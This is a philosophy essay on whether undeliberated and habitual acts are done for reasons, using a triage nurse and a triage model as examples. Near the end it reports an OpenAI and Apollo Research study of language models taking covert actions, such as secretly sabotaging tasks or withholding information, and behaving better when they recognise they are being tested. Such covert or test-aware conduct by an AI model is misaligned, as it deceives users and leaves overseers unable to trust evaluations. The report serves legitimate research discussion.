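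The problem especially affects undeliberated behaviour. The nurse wants the sickest patient to go first, and she has learned that grey skin is a bad sign. That desire and belief might both help cause her to call the man in, just as the climber's desire and belief helped cause him to loosen his grip. Davidson thought that in normal cases the desire and belief work "through a course of practical reasoning", but he doubted that anyone could say in general terms what that involves.

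Kalis and Ometto argue that Railton and Arpaly can't solve the problem without giving up what is distinctive about their view. They consider remedies that other philosophers have proposed, such as requiring the agent to have in mind a plan of how the act will bring about the result, or to endorse the desire as a reason. Each of these brings back the awareness or the reasoning that Railton said was absent from fluent agency. Kalis and Ometto also ask how anyone can know that the unconscious states exist. It looks suspiciously convenient to suppose that they are present in just those cases where we would like to say that a person acted for a reason.

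The second complaint is fair, but experiments can sometimes meet it. Adams and Dickinson found out what their rats had stored about the lever by putting them off the food, without needing any report from them. The first complaint is less secure, because it assumes that only awareness or reasoning could distinguish the climber from someone who lets go on purpose. *Habits in action* (Pollard, 2002) quotes, for another purpose, a description by Harry Frankfurt that suggests a different way. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and does nothing. The car is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready to correct it if it drifts.

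The climber's grip is not guided in this way. Suppose the rope had snagged on his glove. A climber who was letting go on purpose would have shaken it free, whereas one whose hands had slipped would have had reason only to grab it again. The two differ in how they would have responded to a change in conditions, and we can describe that difference without saying that the climber was reasoning. A basketball player makes purposeful adjustments like the first climber's many times a minute. Kalis and Ometto might reply that a thermostat also makes corrections but has no reasons. That would be true, but it would be a different objection, about which kinds of thing can have reasons.

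### Anscombe's question

Kalis and Ometto would replace the search for causes of the right kind with an account from Elizabeth Anscombe, who held in 1957 that an act is intentional when the question "why?", asked in the sense that seeks the agent's reason, applies to it. In that sense, the question doesn't apply to someone who is leaning on a doorbell without realising it. Asked "Why are you ringing?", she would answer "I didn't know I was." It still doesn't apply if she looks round, sees her shoulder on the bell and infers that she is ringing it, because someone who rings on purpose knows it without having to look.

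This knowledge also covers what the act is for. Kalis and Ometto give the example of a cook who picks up an onion to chop it, chops onions to make risotto, and makes risotto for Christmas dinner. She can give these reasons at any moment while she works, without having rehearsed them. If she reaches for one more onion, she knows that it is for the risotto, even though she didn't think about onions first. On this account, practical reasoning consists in knowing how the steps serve the end, so a person can reason throughout an act without deliberating before it.

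Habit now looks like much less of a threat to acting for a reason. Someone who reaches for her running shoes at nine every morning knows that she is doing it to go for a run, and that is a reason even if the clock prompted her. Psychologists have found that strong habits often don't match the intentions people reported earlier. Kalis and Ometto reply that what matters is whether the person can say why she is acting while she does it, not what she intended earlier. They respond in the same way to research on ball players who, when asked why they are running to a certain spot, give a false account of how the ball moves. The players are wrong about the physics, but they know that they are running there to catch the ball.

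Kalis and Ometto accept two consequences of their account. Because it defines an intentional act by what the agent takes herself to be doing, she can't be mistaken about how her own means serve her ends, though she can deceive herself about a great deal else. Behaviour that she can't explain in this way also doesn't count as done for a reason. On this account, the Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away in formation acted for a reason only if they could have said, as they marched, what they were doing and why.

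In the triage case, the nurse can say at once, "I'm taking him through so that a doctor can see him," which shows that she acted intentionally and for an end. But the woman in the waiting room, who also wants to see a doctor, is asking why the nurse chose him, and the nurse's knowledge of means and ends may not include the answer. A nurse responding to grey skin and a nurse responding to a likeness to a dead patient could both describe what they are doing in the same words. Anscombe's question therefore separates acts from sneezes well, but it doesn't identify the feature of the man that made the difference. To identify that feature, we need something closer to what Arpaly and Railton were looking for.

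Kieran Setiya, who also starts from Anscombe, separates the agent's answer from any claim that the act was justified. Silverstein discusses Setiya's example of a man who runs out of a burning house while his family is trapped upstairs. Asked why, he says that the house is on fire. Asked how that could justify leaving them, he admits that it can't, but says that it is still why he ran. For Setiya, people can know their reason without seeing it as a good one. Silverstein objects that this doesn't explain why the creatures that can act for reasons are also the ones we can sensibly criticise for acting on bad ones. If these were two separate abilities, we might expect to find one without the other. Silverstein suggests that people may be able to respond to the justifying force of a reason without thinking of it as a reason. That would fit the nurse's case well, but Silverstein warns that it works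 only if we can explain in other terms what a normative reason is, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can.

### Habits as explanations

Pollard rejects the assumption, shared by all these views, that an undeliberated act is rational only if someone can find the reason it was done for. He argues in his thesis that habitual acts are rational and responsible but are not done for reasons.

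Pollard's argument starts with a person brushing her teeth in the morning. She might be responding to the time of day, to being in the bathroom, or to a craving for peppermint. We could give endless other descriptions of the consideration she is acting on, and nothing in her half-awake state of mind favours one over another. Since a consideration has to come under some description before it can justify anything, Pollard concludes that she does not act in the light of any consideration. Afterwards she may well be able to justify what she did, but that justification is not the reason for which she did it.

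So Pollard bases responsibility on control instead. A person controls a habitual act if she can notice when there is good reason to intervene and can then do so. On a habitual walk to work, she may step round a crowd, or abandon the walk because floods have closed the office. Like the driver of Frankfurt's coasting car, she need not actually intervene to be in control. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that responsibility can't depend on the power to make things go differently. They imagined a learner, Sally, who steers right in a car with dual controls. Had she tried to go any other way, her instructor would have forced the car to the right. Sally couldn't have made the car go elsewhere, yet she seems responsible for the turn. Pollard replies that the instructor then shares the responsibility, and that for habits the agent's own ability to intervene matters, not what somebody else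 might do.

Pollard holds that an act is rational if it is not irrational, just as English law permits whatever it does not forbid. A habitual act meets this standard if the habit is not irrational and nothing about the occasion gives the person good reason to depart from it. Pollard sets the standard this low because people act from habit for most of the day. If only acts done for reasons were rational, rational beings would spend most of their lives not acting rationally.

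The standard suits a walk to work, where one route is as good as another, but it is too low for a triage desk. The woman wants to know what favoured sending the man first, not just that doing so was not irrational. Pollard's argument about toothbrushing is also weaker when we apply it to the nurse. There may be no fact about which description she had in mind, but there can be a fact about which of the man's features she was responding to. We could find out by asking whom she would have called if his skin had been pink and dry. Pollard is right about her if a reason has to be present to the mind under a description, but his argument does not apply to her if, as Arpaly thinks, it is enough that the feature guided what she did.

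Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, avoids the choice by distinguishing acts that occur because they are in fact reasonable from acts that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may simply run. Running may make sense because it will get her there in time, or because the driver will see her and wait, but she may have neither fact in mind and feel only dismay at the thought of missing the bus. Butterfill reserves the phrase "done for reasons" for acts that involve the agent's own awareness of the reasons. So part of the quarrel is about words, and Korsgaard and Railton could each be right about a different kind of act. It is still unclear whether the unreflective kind belongs to the agent fully enough for someone to demand an answer from her, and whether the facts that make it reasonable must come from her learning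 history or could be facts about the present case.

People also explain acts by the habit itself. In Pollard's later article, *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006), the everyday examples include someone putting the kettle on through force of habit and someone missing a turning because she drove straight on as usual. These explanations refer to something the person regularly does in certain circumstances and now does automatically. The philosopher Maria Alvarez says they give a reason why the person acted, not a reason for which she acted. In the terms used for the triage case, the habit is an explanatory reason and not a motivating one. If the nurse says "I always send men like that through", the woman learns about the nurse's habit but doesn't yet learn anything about the man.

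Someone can act out of habit and for a reason at the same time, as when a driver takes the usual road out of habit and also in order to get home. *Familiar Paths* (Hornett, 2021) argues that habits also help to supply the reasons for which people act. On this view, a habit is a tendency to do something for the reason that it is familiar, and only someone with the right history can have that reason. *The Force of Habit* (Hornett, 2023) identifies the pull of a habit with the feeling of familiarity. The more common view is that habit works by bypassing deliberation, so a dentist who wonders whether to wash his hands between patients is not washing them from force of habit.

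Against the usual view, Hornett discusses a case from Christos Douskos. Helen always stays at the same London hotel. She learns that others are cheaper, thinks it over, and goes back to her usual one because it feels like home. She seems to have acted from habit and deliberation at once. Hornett does not think the case is decisive on its own and offers four more. If they succeed, the fact that an act is habitual doesn't even show that the agent failed to deliberate.

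Familiarity is a good reason for choosing a hotel but a poor one for choosing which patient goes first. If the nurse sent the man first because sending such men first feels familiar to her, she had a motivating reason, but it had nothing to do with his heart.

### Testing the nurse

After this dispute, we can still examine an undeliberated act by asking whether it was sensitive to the consideration in question, whether the agent could have stopped or adjusted it, and how she answers when asked why she did it.

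Whether the nurse was sensitive to signs of serious illness depends on what she would have done in other cases. If she was, she would not have called the same man first had his skin been pink and dry, and she would have called in a woman with the same grey, sweating face just as quickly. If she is quick only with men who look like the patient who died, she was responding to the likeness rather than the illness. The hospital could check this without relying on her word, by reviewing past shifts or sending in actors. It could run the same comparisons on the triage model, though a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that a model has motivating reasons.

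An act can depend on a consideration without being done for that reason. The panicked runner's flight depended on the alarm, and the climber's slip depended on what he believed about the rope. We also need to know what happens when something counts against the act, such as whether the runner would stop on hearing that it was only a drill. Suppose the man stands up when the nurse calls him, and she sees grey make-up on his collar. He is an actor who has come straight from the theatre with indigestion. If she was responding to grey skin as a sign of illness, she will sit him down again, but if she has only a fixed reaction to grey faces, she will take him through.

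The nurse has time to change her mind. Hardwick's key-pressing experiment showed that practised people can override an old response if they have a moment, and she has longer than that as she crosses the waiting room. But she also has to notice that something is wrong. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) points out that nobody can settle whether to reopen deliberation by deliberating about it, so it takes an intelligence that is not itself deliberative. The regress argument therefore applies to stopping as well as to starting. A good triage nurse has to learn both whom to call and when to distrust her first impression, and a long run of quick, correct choices is better evidence that she has learned the first than that she has learned the second. If she can do both, then by Pollard's standard the act is hers and she is responsible for it, whether or not we can name her reason.

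Her answer to "why?" matters differently on each view. For Kalis and Ometto, it is enough that she can say, as she walks the man through, that she is getting him to a doctor. Korsgaard requires her to have recognised the man's condition as a reason at the time. McAninch's requirement falls between these two. She need not have known what moved her, but once she finds out, she must be able to stand by it or disown it, and disowning it must change what she does.

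McAninch imagines two men, Robert and Frank, who keep putting off a medical check-up because they are afraid of bad news, though neither has admitted it to himself. When Robert's spouse points this out, he sees that it is a bad reason and makes an appointment. Frank agrees that it is a bad reason but still can't go. Fear was the motivating reason for both men, but only Robert is answerable for acting on it, because only his behaviour responds to his own judgement of the reason. The nurse could be in either position. Suppose a colleague reviews her shifts and shows her that she favours men who resemble the one who died. If she says that this is no reason to put anyone first, and her choices change, she is like Robert. If she says so but her choices stay the same, she is like Frank, and the hospital should stop relying on her first glance. The answer she gives before anyone checks may be false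 in either case, since people can sincerely misreport what moved them.

A nurse can meet all of these criteria and still act for a bad reason. A nurse who waves a man through because he is a colleague's father would not have done it for a stranger, could have stopped at any moment, and knows why she did it.

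## Whether the history of learning can supply the reasons

If the nurse can't say what moved her, the reasons for her choice might still lie in how she learned to choose. Over twenty years of nursing, she learned to respond quickly to grey-faced people, and some fact about the patients she saw explains why she learned that and not something else. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of belief and action on such facts in *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

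### Dretske's account

Dretske wanted to know what is left for reasons to explain if neuroscience can explain every movement of a person's body. His answer separates two questions about the same behaviour. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate them with a garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts a motor. Dretske calls the rise in temperature the triggering cause, because it explains why the door opens at that moment. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to connect the thermostat to the door in the first place. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in hot weather, or did it as a joke.

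Dretske holds that when we explain what people do by their reasons, we are giving structuring causes. An animal has no electrician, but learning can do the same job. His standard case is a rat whose lever delivers food only while a light is on:

1. Behaviour is a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. If the rat presses the lever, something inside it moves its paw. If an experimenter pushes the paw down, the paw moves but the rat hasn't done anything.
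2. Some internal states indicate conditions in the world, meaning that they reliably go together with those conditions. A wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth. Some state of the rat, C, indicates that the light is on, but at first C does not make the rat press.
3. The rat happens to press while the light is on, and gets food. After this has happened several times, C begins to cause pressing.
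4. C gained this control because it indicates the light. A state that indicated footsteps in the corridor would not have gained it, since footsteps had nothing to do with when pressing paid off.
5. C now has the function of indicating the light, and Dretske says that it represents the light. It can also misrepresent, if something sets it off in the dark. He counts it as a simple belief.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, sets out the matching account of desire, on which the rat's desire for food is its tendency to form links of this kind when a movement brings food.

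On this account, the history of learning can supply the reasons that model-free learning seemed to discard. The stored value of a lever press does not refer to food, but food played a part in every event that raised that value.

Lockery and Stich checked Dretske's account against what biologists knew about conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Experimenters paired activity in one touch-sensitive nerve cell with a shock to the tail. Afterwards that cell produced a stronger gill response, but a similar cell whose activity they had not paired with the shock did not. The slug is an imperfect match for the rat, because the shock came whatever the slug did, and training only strengthened a connection that already existed. Lockery and Stich argue that neither point matters. Dretske needs only that what a cell indicates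 explains why that cell gained control, and in the slug it does.

### What the learned state is about

Lockery and Stich are less satisfied with step 5. They discuss a bird that has eaten several monarch butterflies, which taste foul because they store a poison from the milkweed they feed on. The bird now avoids monarchs, including the occasional one that has stored no poison, and viceroys, a harmless species that looks like the monarch. The same internal state responds to all of them, so it could represent monarchs, foul-tasting monarchs or anything with that wing pattern.

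On Dretske's theory, the bird's internal state represents foul-tasting monarchs, because only they taught the bird to stay away. But suppose a rat gets food for only some of its presses when a light flashes. By the same reasoning, its internal state would represent only the flashes that led to food. That seems wrong, because the rat presses at every flash and can't tell them apart. If instead a state represents whatever triggers it, the bird never mistakes a viceroy for a monarch, and the theory can't account for false belief.

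A defender could make the vaguer claim that the bird has learned to avoid butterflies that look a certain way, in a place where many of them taste foul. Lockery and Stich accept roughly that much. They agree that a wiring diagram can't explain why one hungry bird avoids viceroys while another of the same species eats them, so we also need the birds' histories. But they deny that such a history produces beliefs as precise as human ones. Oedipus, for example, believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry without believing that his mother would be.

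The nurse's history has the same limitation. If grey skin, serious illness and a resemblance to a patient who died always occurred together in her experience, that experience can't show which of them she now responds to.

### Whether the meaning comes too late

Ludwig raises a different problem, which is that people act flexibly on what they believe. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Dretske explains only why a state causes the movement that learning tied it to. His account doesn't explain why the nurse, who learned to call grey-faced people in, sits the grey-faced actor down again when she sees make-up on his collar.

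Dretske could say that learning gives a state a role in combination with other states. Ludwig doubts that reward could teach such a role, because whether something is rewarding depends on its immediate effect on the animal, not on what the animal's internal states are about. That doubt looks weaker now that programs trained by reward alone play superhuman chess, in which the right reply to a threatened piece depends on the whole board. Their success shows that reward can teach flexible behaviour, though not that the programs' internal states mean anything.

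Ludwig's main objection concerns timing. On Dretske's account, C represents the light only once it has gained control of the paw, so its representing the light can't explain how it gained control, any more than a medal can explain why the runner won. The earlier fact that C indicated the light explains that. Dretske replied, at a meeting in 1991, that the meaning is still relevant because it points to this earlier fact. Ludwig answers that we might as well cite the fact directly.

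Ludwig is right about this, but it costs little here, because the nurse's normative reason for hurrying never depended on what her brain represents.

 

A critic can go further and deny that indication is the structuring cause either. C indicates the light only if it reliably occurs with it, but learning responds only to what actually happened. Imagine a rat with a defective visual system in which C occurs at random but, by luck, occurs exactly when the light is on over thirty trials. The rat's brain will strengthen the same connection as a healthy rat's. In both animals, the structuring cause seems to be the thirty occasions on which C, the press and the food occurred together. Dretske could reply that in the healthy rat, C's reliable link to the light explains why they kept occurring together. That is true, but it makes indication a more remote cause, and the other rat learned without it.

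The difference between the two rats matters for justification. A nurse could learn to hurry grey-faced patients because grey skin is a real sign of danger, or because the first fifty she saw happened to be very ill. Her history would explain her behaviour equally well in both cases.

Ludwig also doubts that people are asking about the past when they ask for someone's reasons. If a person had come into existence five minutes ago with all the usual beliefs and desires, we would still explain that person's actions by citing those beliefs and desires. Dretske would have to say that this explanation is wrong. The woman in the waiting room isn't asking about the nurse's past either.

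### Whose reasons these are

A trait can exist for a reason that never occurred to anyone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. His best-known example is the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the other chicks would compete with it for food. The cuckoo doesn't know this, and natural selection has no mind, but the advantage explains why cuckoos that behaved this way left more descendants.

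Learned behaviour comes from the individual's own experience. A bird that avoids monarchs has tasted one, whereas the cuckoo has never met the competition it is preventing. If monarchs stopped storing poison, a bird that tried a few more could change its behaviour within its own lifetime. But the bird may have kept only a tendency to turn away. In that case, the foul taste explains the tendency, but nothing in the bird now represents the taste as the reason for turning away, and the rationale is as free-floating as the cuckoo's.

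In the garage, the reasons are the owner's. The triage model is a mixed case. Its developers decided to score rankings by how patients fared, and their reasons for that decision help to explain everything the model does. But they decided nothing about grey skin. The model learned to use it from patient records, and quite possibly nobody ever had the reason for using it in mind. If the hospital tells the woman that the model put the man first because grey skin is a sign of a heart attack, it is giving a reason it worked out afterwards. That reason may be a good one, and may truly explain the ranking, even if it was nobody's motivating reason.

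A reason the nurse discovers in her own history can still become hers if she responds to the discovery as McAninch requires.

### When feedback rewards the wrong thing

Structuring causes explain bad wiring as well as good. Suppose the developers of the triage model can't find out how patients fared in the long run, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. They give the model a point whenever the patient it puts first is later admitted to hospital. Doctors often admit patients overnight if they live alone, because nobody at home can watch them. The invented figures below show the result.

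| | Patients who live alone | Patients who live with others |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 100 | 100 |
| Given a bed | 60 | 40 |
| In urgent need on arrival | 20 | 30 |

The model earns more points by favouring patients who live alone, although fewer of them need urgent care. Every step of Dretske's account applies to this case. An internal state indicates that a patient lives alone, and training gives that state control of the ranking because these patients are more likely to get a bed.

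The man with the heart attack arrives, and the model puts him first because it has learned to link living alone with priority. The choice is right and this explanation of it is true, but it gives no reason to treat him before the woman. The next day, the same link could put a man with a sprained wrist who lives alone ahead of a mother with a dangerous infection.

The mistake is visible here because the patients who got beds in the figures are not exactly the urgent patients. If every urgent patient had got a bed and nobody else had, rewarding beds and rewarding urgency would have produced the same training. Nobody could tell from the scores which of the two the model had learned to favour, just as nobody could tell whether the bird had learned about monarchs or about foul-tasting monarchs. Even a complete history shows only what earned points, so somebody still has to argue that those were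 the right things to reward.

People learn from proxies too. A nurse rarely finds out what became of her patients, but she hears at once from an irritated doctor or a shouting relative, so twenty years of nursing could teach her to avoid complaints.

### Judging the habit instead of the act

Someone who reviews a procedure can supply the judgement that feedback leaves out. According to Owens's *Habitual agency* (2017), acting from habit is free because we can judge our habits in this way, even though we don't judge each act.

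Owens describes Sarah, who meets an author at a party and mentions having read the author's new book. The author asks about a chapter Sarah disliked. The truth will hurt the author, can't improve the book and may damage Sarah's career. She thinks "I'm no liar" and says that she had some reservations. Owens stipulates that she sees no good in telling the truth on this occasion. Many philosophers, including Joseph Raz, hold that people act intentionally only if they see some good in what they are doing. They would compare Sarah to a man who eats sawdust because he craves it, without expecting pleasure or relief. But Sarah's behaviour, unlike his, makes perfect sense.

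Owens explains the difference by Sarah's attitude to her habit. Sarah became truthful by choosing to tell the truth many times, for various reasons, and she would not let the habit determine what she does if she thought truthfulness worthless. She needn't have asked herself whether truthfulness is a virtue, as long as she does not judge that it isn't one. Nail-biting fails this test, even if the biter could stop on learning that it disgusts people, because the biter never chose to do it in the first place.

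A policy is a general decision to act in a certain way. A man who decides to run every lunchtime for his health can sensibly ignore a shower of rain. But if he learns that running is likely to give him a seizure, his policy no longer makes sense of his running, because the reason for it has gone. A habit, unlike a policy, may have no founding reason. Someone might walk on Monday for the sunshine, on Tuesday as a break from work and on Wednesday to escape a family row, and by Friday be in the habit of walking. Owens concludes that the habit can make sense of another walk even if none of those reasons still applies. Hornett thinks familiarity itself supplies a reason in such cases, but Owens thinks none is needed.

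We can make sense of an act without justifying it. Owens accepts that no reasoning leads from the value of a habit to the value of a particular act, and adds that we can find Sarah intelligible without sharing her view of truthfulness. The author could admire her honesty in general and still ask why this remark was worth the hurt it caused.

The argument also depends on habits that are valuable for their own sake. Owens doubts that a habit valued only for its effects can make sense of an act that plainly won't have those effects. Quick triage is valuable because it saves lives. If the nurse knew that rushing this man through would do nobody any good, she could not defend it by saying that her habit is a good one. Usually she doesn't know that, and she has the habit because she has no time to find out.

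### Educated intuitions

Owens asks what the agent would think of the habit now. In *Educated Intuitions*, Sauer (2014) looks instead at the reasoning that went into forming it. Sauer is responding to psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt, who argue that moral judgements come from quick intuitions and that people make up the reasons afterwards. Sauer agrees that the judgements are quick and that the reasoning often comes later, but denies that the reasons must therefore be made up.

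A cyclist rides home from work on autopilot, unlocking the bike, leaving the car park and taking each corner without thinking. But she acquired these habits because she wanted to get home, and if she says so later, she is reporting the reason that shaped them. Sauer proposes the general principle that if we would call a process rational when someone carries it out slowly and consciously, we should still call it rational once practice has made it automatic.

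The principle is plausible if the process stays the same. Sauer assumes that practice changes only how the process runs, but practice may also remove steps. As a trainee, the nurse might have inferred a likely heart attack from grey skin, sweating and chest pain together. If she now reacts to grey skin alone, her reaction comes from that reasoning but isn't a faster version of it. And if she learned from feedback without ever reasoning about it, there was no rational process for practice to preserve.

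Sauer allows that intuitions can come from experience as well as from teaching, and the evidence on teaching shows how reasons might shape an intuition. In studies that Sauer cites, Judith Smetana found that parents give different reasons for different rules. Parents talk about order and rules when a child breaks a convention, but when a child hurts another child, they ask the child to think about the other's feelings or rights. Sauer thinks this is how children learn to tell moral rules from conventions. A child who knew only which acts had led to a scolding would have less to help them judge a new act.

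A reason can also come to support a judgement after it has been made. Suppose a man turns against torture because he loves a woman who opposes it, and then says that torture violates human dignity. Sauer suggests asking what he would do if somebody refuted the argument from dignity. If he would reconsider his judgement, the argument now helps to sustain it, but if he would keep the judgement regardless, he is only rationalising. In *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* (2017), Sauer likewise holds that reasoning helps to correct intuitions as well as form them.

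A good education doesn't guarantee a good intuition, though. Peter Railton, James Woodward and John Allman argue that moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning systems. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* objects that even if this is true, philosophers who appeal to an intuition still owe some reason to trust it. Similarly, a triage nurse who learned to recognise heart attacks from careful teachers, but mostly in men, might be slow to recognise one in a woman with stomach pain.

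### When approval reaches a single act

Approving of a training procedure may not justify an act that results from it. Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba in 1962 marched away in formation, even though the Soviet Union had worked hard to hide the deployment. The CIA says a Soviet marshal travelled to the island as "Engineer Petrov". According to Smithsonian Magazine, Soviet troops walled off parts of the port of Mariel, and even the Cuban military had to stay out. Reports of young Soviet men in checkered shirts and ill-fitting trousers still reached American intelligence analysts.

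Armies have good reasons for drill. It moves large numbers of people without confusion and trains them to act together under pressure. Officers had thought about those reasons, and the soldiers may well have agreed with them. But marching in formation shows onlookers that the marchers are soldiers, and on this mission they had to hide that. Their approval of drill did not extend to drill that defeated the purpose of the mission, whether or not any soldier noticed.

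Owens's distinction between making sense of an act and justifying it applies here too. A soldier who valued discipline for its own sake might find his marching intelligible, but he could not justify it on that ground to comrades it endangered. Owens thinks even intelligibility has limits. He says that keeping one's clothes on at a nudist beach out of habit would look compulsive if the penalty were death.

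Approval can't lapse every time something counts against an act, because a good procedure is partly meant to exclude some considerations. The runner ignores the rain, and a truthful person doesn't consider whether a lie would help her get promoted. A triage nurse should ignore that one patient is a colleague's father and that another is shouting. A useful test is whether the people who approved the procedure, given their reasons, would have made an exception if they had thought of this situation. Soviet officers would surely have made one for secret landings. A hospital that decided to put suspected heart attacks ahead of earlier arrivals would not make one for the woman's forty-minute wait, since it had already taken long waits into account.

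So the hospital can offer the woman a justification that doesn't depend on what the nurse was thinking. It can explain why it approved the procedure and show that those reasons apply to the man and that nothing about her own case called for an exception. It can't justify the model that favours people who live alone in this way. The hospital approved that model because it was supposed to find the sickest patients. It didn't know about the link to living alone and would have rejected that link if it had.

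### Teaching a language model the reasons

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, face much the same choice as Smetana's parents. They can train a model only on examples of good behaviour, or also teach it the principles behind them. OpenAI took the second approach in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). In earlier methods, written safety rules helped determine which answers earned a reward, but the model being trained never saw the rules.

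OpenAI's researchers instead showed a model the relevant rules and had it use them to reason about each request. They kept the responses that a second model rated highly against the rules. Then they deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so it had to learn and recall the rules. In a further stage, a judging model that had the rules scored the answers without seeing the reasoning.

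In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used this method to train two models on written principles forbidding covert actions, such as secretly sabotaging a task or withholding information from the user. The training generalised well to situations unlike its examples, where the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. But the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this reduced covert actions too, so the improvement in ordinary use may be smaller.

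These figures compare each model before and after training that included both principles and examples of good behaviour, so they don't isolate the effect of the principles. To measure that effect, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on the same requests and answers, include the reasoning for only one copy, and test both on unfamiliar cases, especially those where copying the examples and following the principle lead to different answers. A triage model trained only on examples might keep favouring people who live alone even when others are sicker. If a model that had also learned "put the sickest first" stopped favouring them in those cases, the principle would have changed its behaviour, and the hospital could defend that principle to the woman.

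## Whether a good track record justifies a single act

The nurse can't tell the woman which considerations she weighed, but she may be able to point to a long record of good choices. Reliabilism, a theory of belief, makes such records central to justification. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argued that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. He therefore proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs.

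Goldman's reliabilism suits learned responses because it doesn't require believers to be able to say what justifies their beliefs. Someone may once have had excellent evidence for a belief and since forgotten all of it. Goldman holds that the belief is still justified, even if the person cannot defend it when asked. The process that produced the belief doesn't have to be perfect either, so a justified belief can be false.

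To apply the theory to action, we need a measure of success other than truth. For a triage nurse, success might be calling the patient who most needs a doctor. The nurse's choice would then be justified if it came from a way of choosing that usually picks that patient. We still have to defend the measure, because the model that favoured people who live alone was also reliable, but at predicting who would get a bed.

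### The chicken-sexer and the clairvoyant

Philosophers often illustrate reliable but inarticulate judgement with the chicken-sexer, who sorts day-old chicks by sex for egg producers. Male and female chicks look almost identical to an untrained eye. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey 2002) reports that experts can sort over 1,000 chicks an hour but say they often have no idea how they decide. One recalled of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel", a belief that was justified on Goldman's theory.

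An observer may still be able to find a reason. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks and asked him to circle the important area in 18 pictures. They noticed that a tiny bump there was rounded in males and flat or concave in females. Novices who read a one-minute explanation of this improved from 60.5% correct to 84%, while novices who took the test twice without it did not improve. The trained novices also began to get the same pictures wrong as professionals did, and the correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The shape of the bump therefore probably guides much of what the experts do, although people can make the same mistakes by different methods.

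Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. In *Reliabilism and Its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) retells BonJour's story of Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against his having this power. Norman has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and believes it. If he thinks he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to think so. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he should dismiss the hunch. BonJour concludes that Norman's belief is irrational either way.

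Some reliabilists reply that Norman's power has the wrong kind of origin. Jack Lyons holds that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through some combination of learning and innate constraints. This excludes a power that a neurosurgeon gave someone as a prank. Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. He imagines a species that has evolved clairvoyance, and a member who was born without it but gained it an hour later from radioactive waste. Her beliefs seem to him as justified as those of a cousin who was born with it.

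Goldman himself replied in 1986 that Norman does have evidence against his power. If he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that his strange hunches turned out to be right. Beddor tests this reply by imagining Norman as a baby, too young to have noticed this, and finds the baby's clairvoyant beliefs much less objectionable.

Goldman's reply is more useful than Lyons's at the triage desk because it concerns what people know about the track record. The nurse and her colleagues have seen at least some of her choices turn out well, so she is better placed than Norman. A hospital that installs a triage model without testing it is in Norman's position, even if the model is good.

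Evidence can also count against a reliable process. Goldman imagines that Jones's parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. His memory is fine, but he isn't justified in ignoring what they say. By the same reasoning, if a trustworthy colleague tells the nurse that she keeps missing a certain kind of patient, she should stop relying on her first glance with those patients until someone has checked, even if the colleague turns out to be wrong.

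### Having good grounds and acting on them

A person can have good grounds for a belief but hold it for some other reason. Goldman says a person is justified "ex ante" in believing something if a reliable way of thinking, applied to what is already in their mind, would lead to the belief. The belief is justified "ex post" only if a reliable way of thinking actually produced it. Suppose a detective has every clue that points to the butler but suspects him because of a dream. The detective is justified ex ante, but the belief is not justified ex post.

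Someone can have good grounds for an act without acting on them. If a nurse waves a man through because he is a colleague's father, his grey, sweating skin gives her good grounds for doing so, but it isn't why she does it. Her good record doesn't justify the choice, because she didn't use the skill that earned her that record.

### When experience produces skill

Twenty years in a job do not guarantee a good record. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders, but they agreed on both conditions.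 They also agreed that people's confidence in their own intuitions is a poor guide to whether those intuitions are right.

In one study, nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

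Chicken-sexing meets both conditions, because the chicks differ visibly and experts check the trainees' work. The five professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed said it took 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and that at their best they averaged 99.4%. These are their own estimates, but hatcheries kept careful records because pay depended on them. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything.

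Picking stocks fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could show that a share was going to rise, its price would already have risen. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026) followed 334 professionally managed funds that invested in large US companies and had beaten the median fund of their type in 2021. Only 15 of them (4.5%) stayed above the median in each of the next four years. If each year had been a coin toss, about 21 would have done so.

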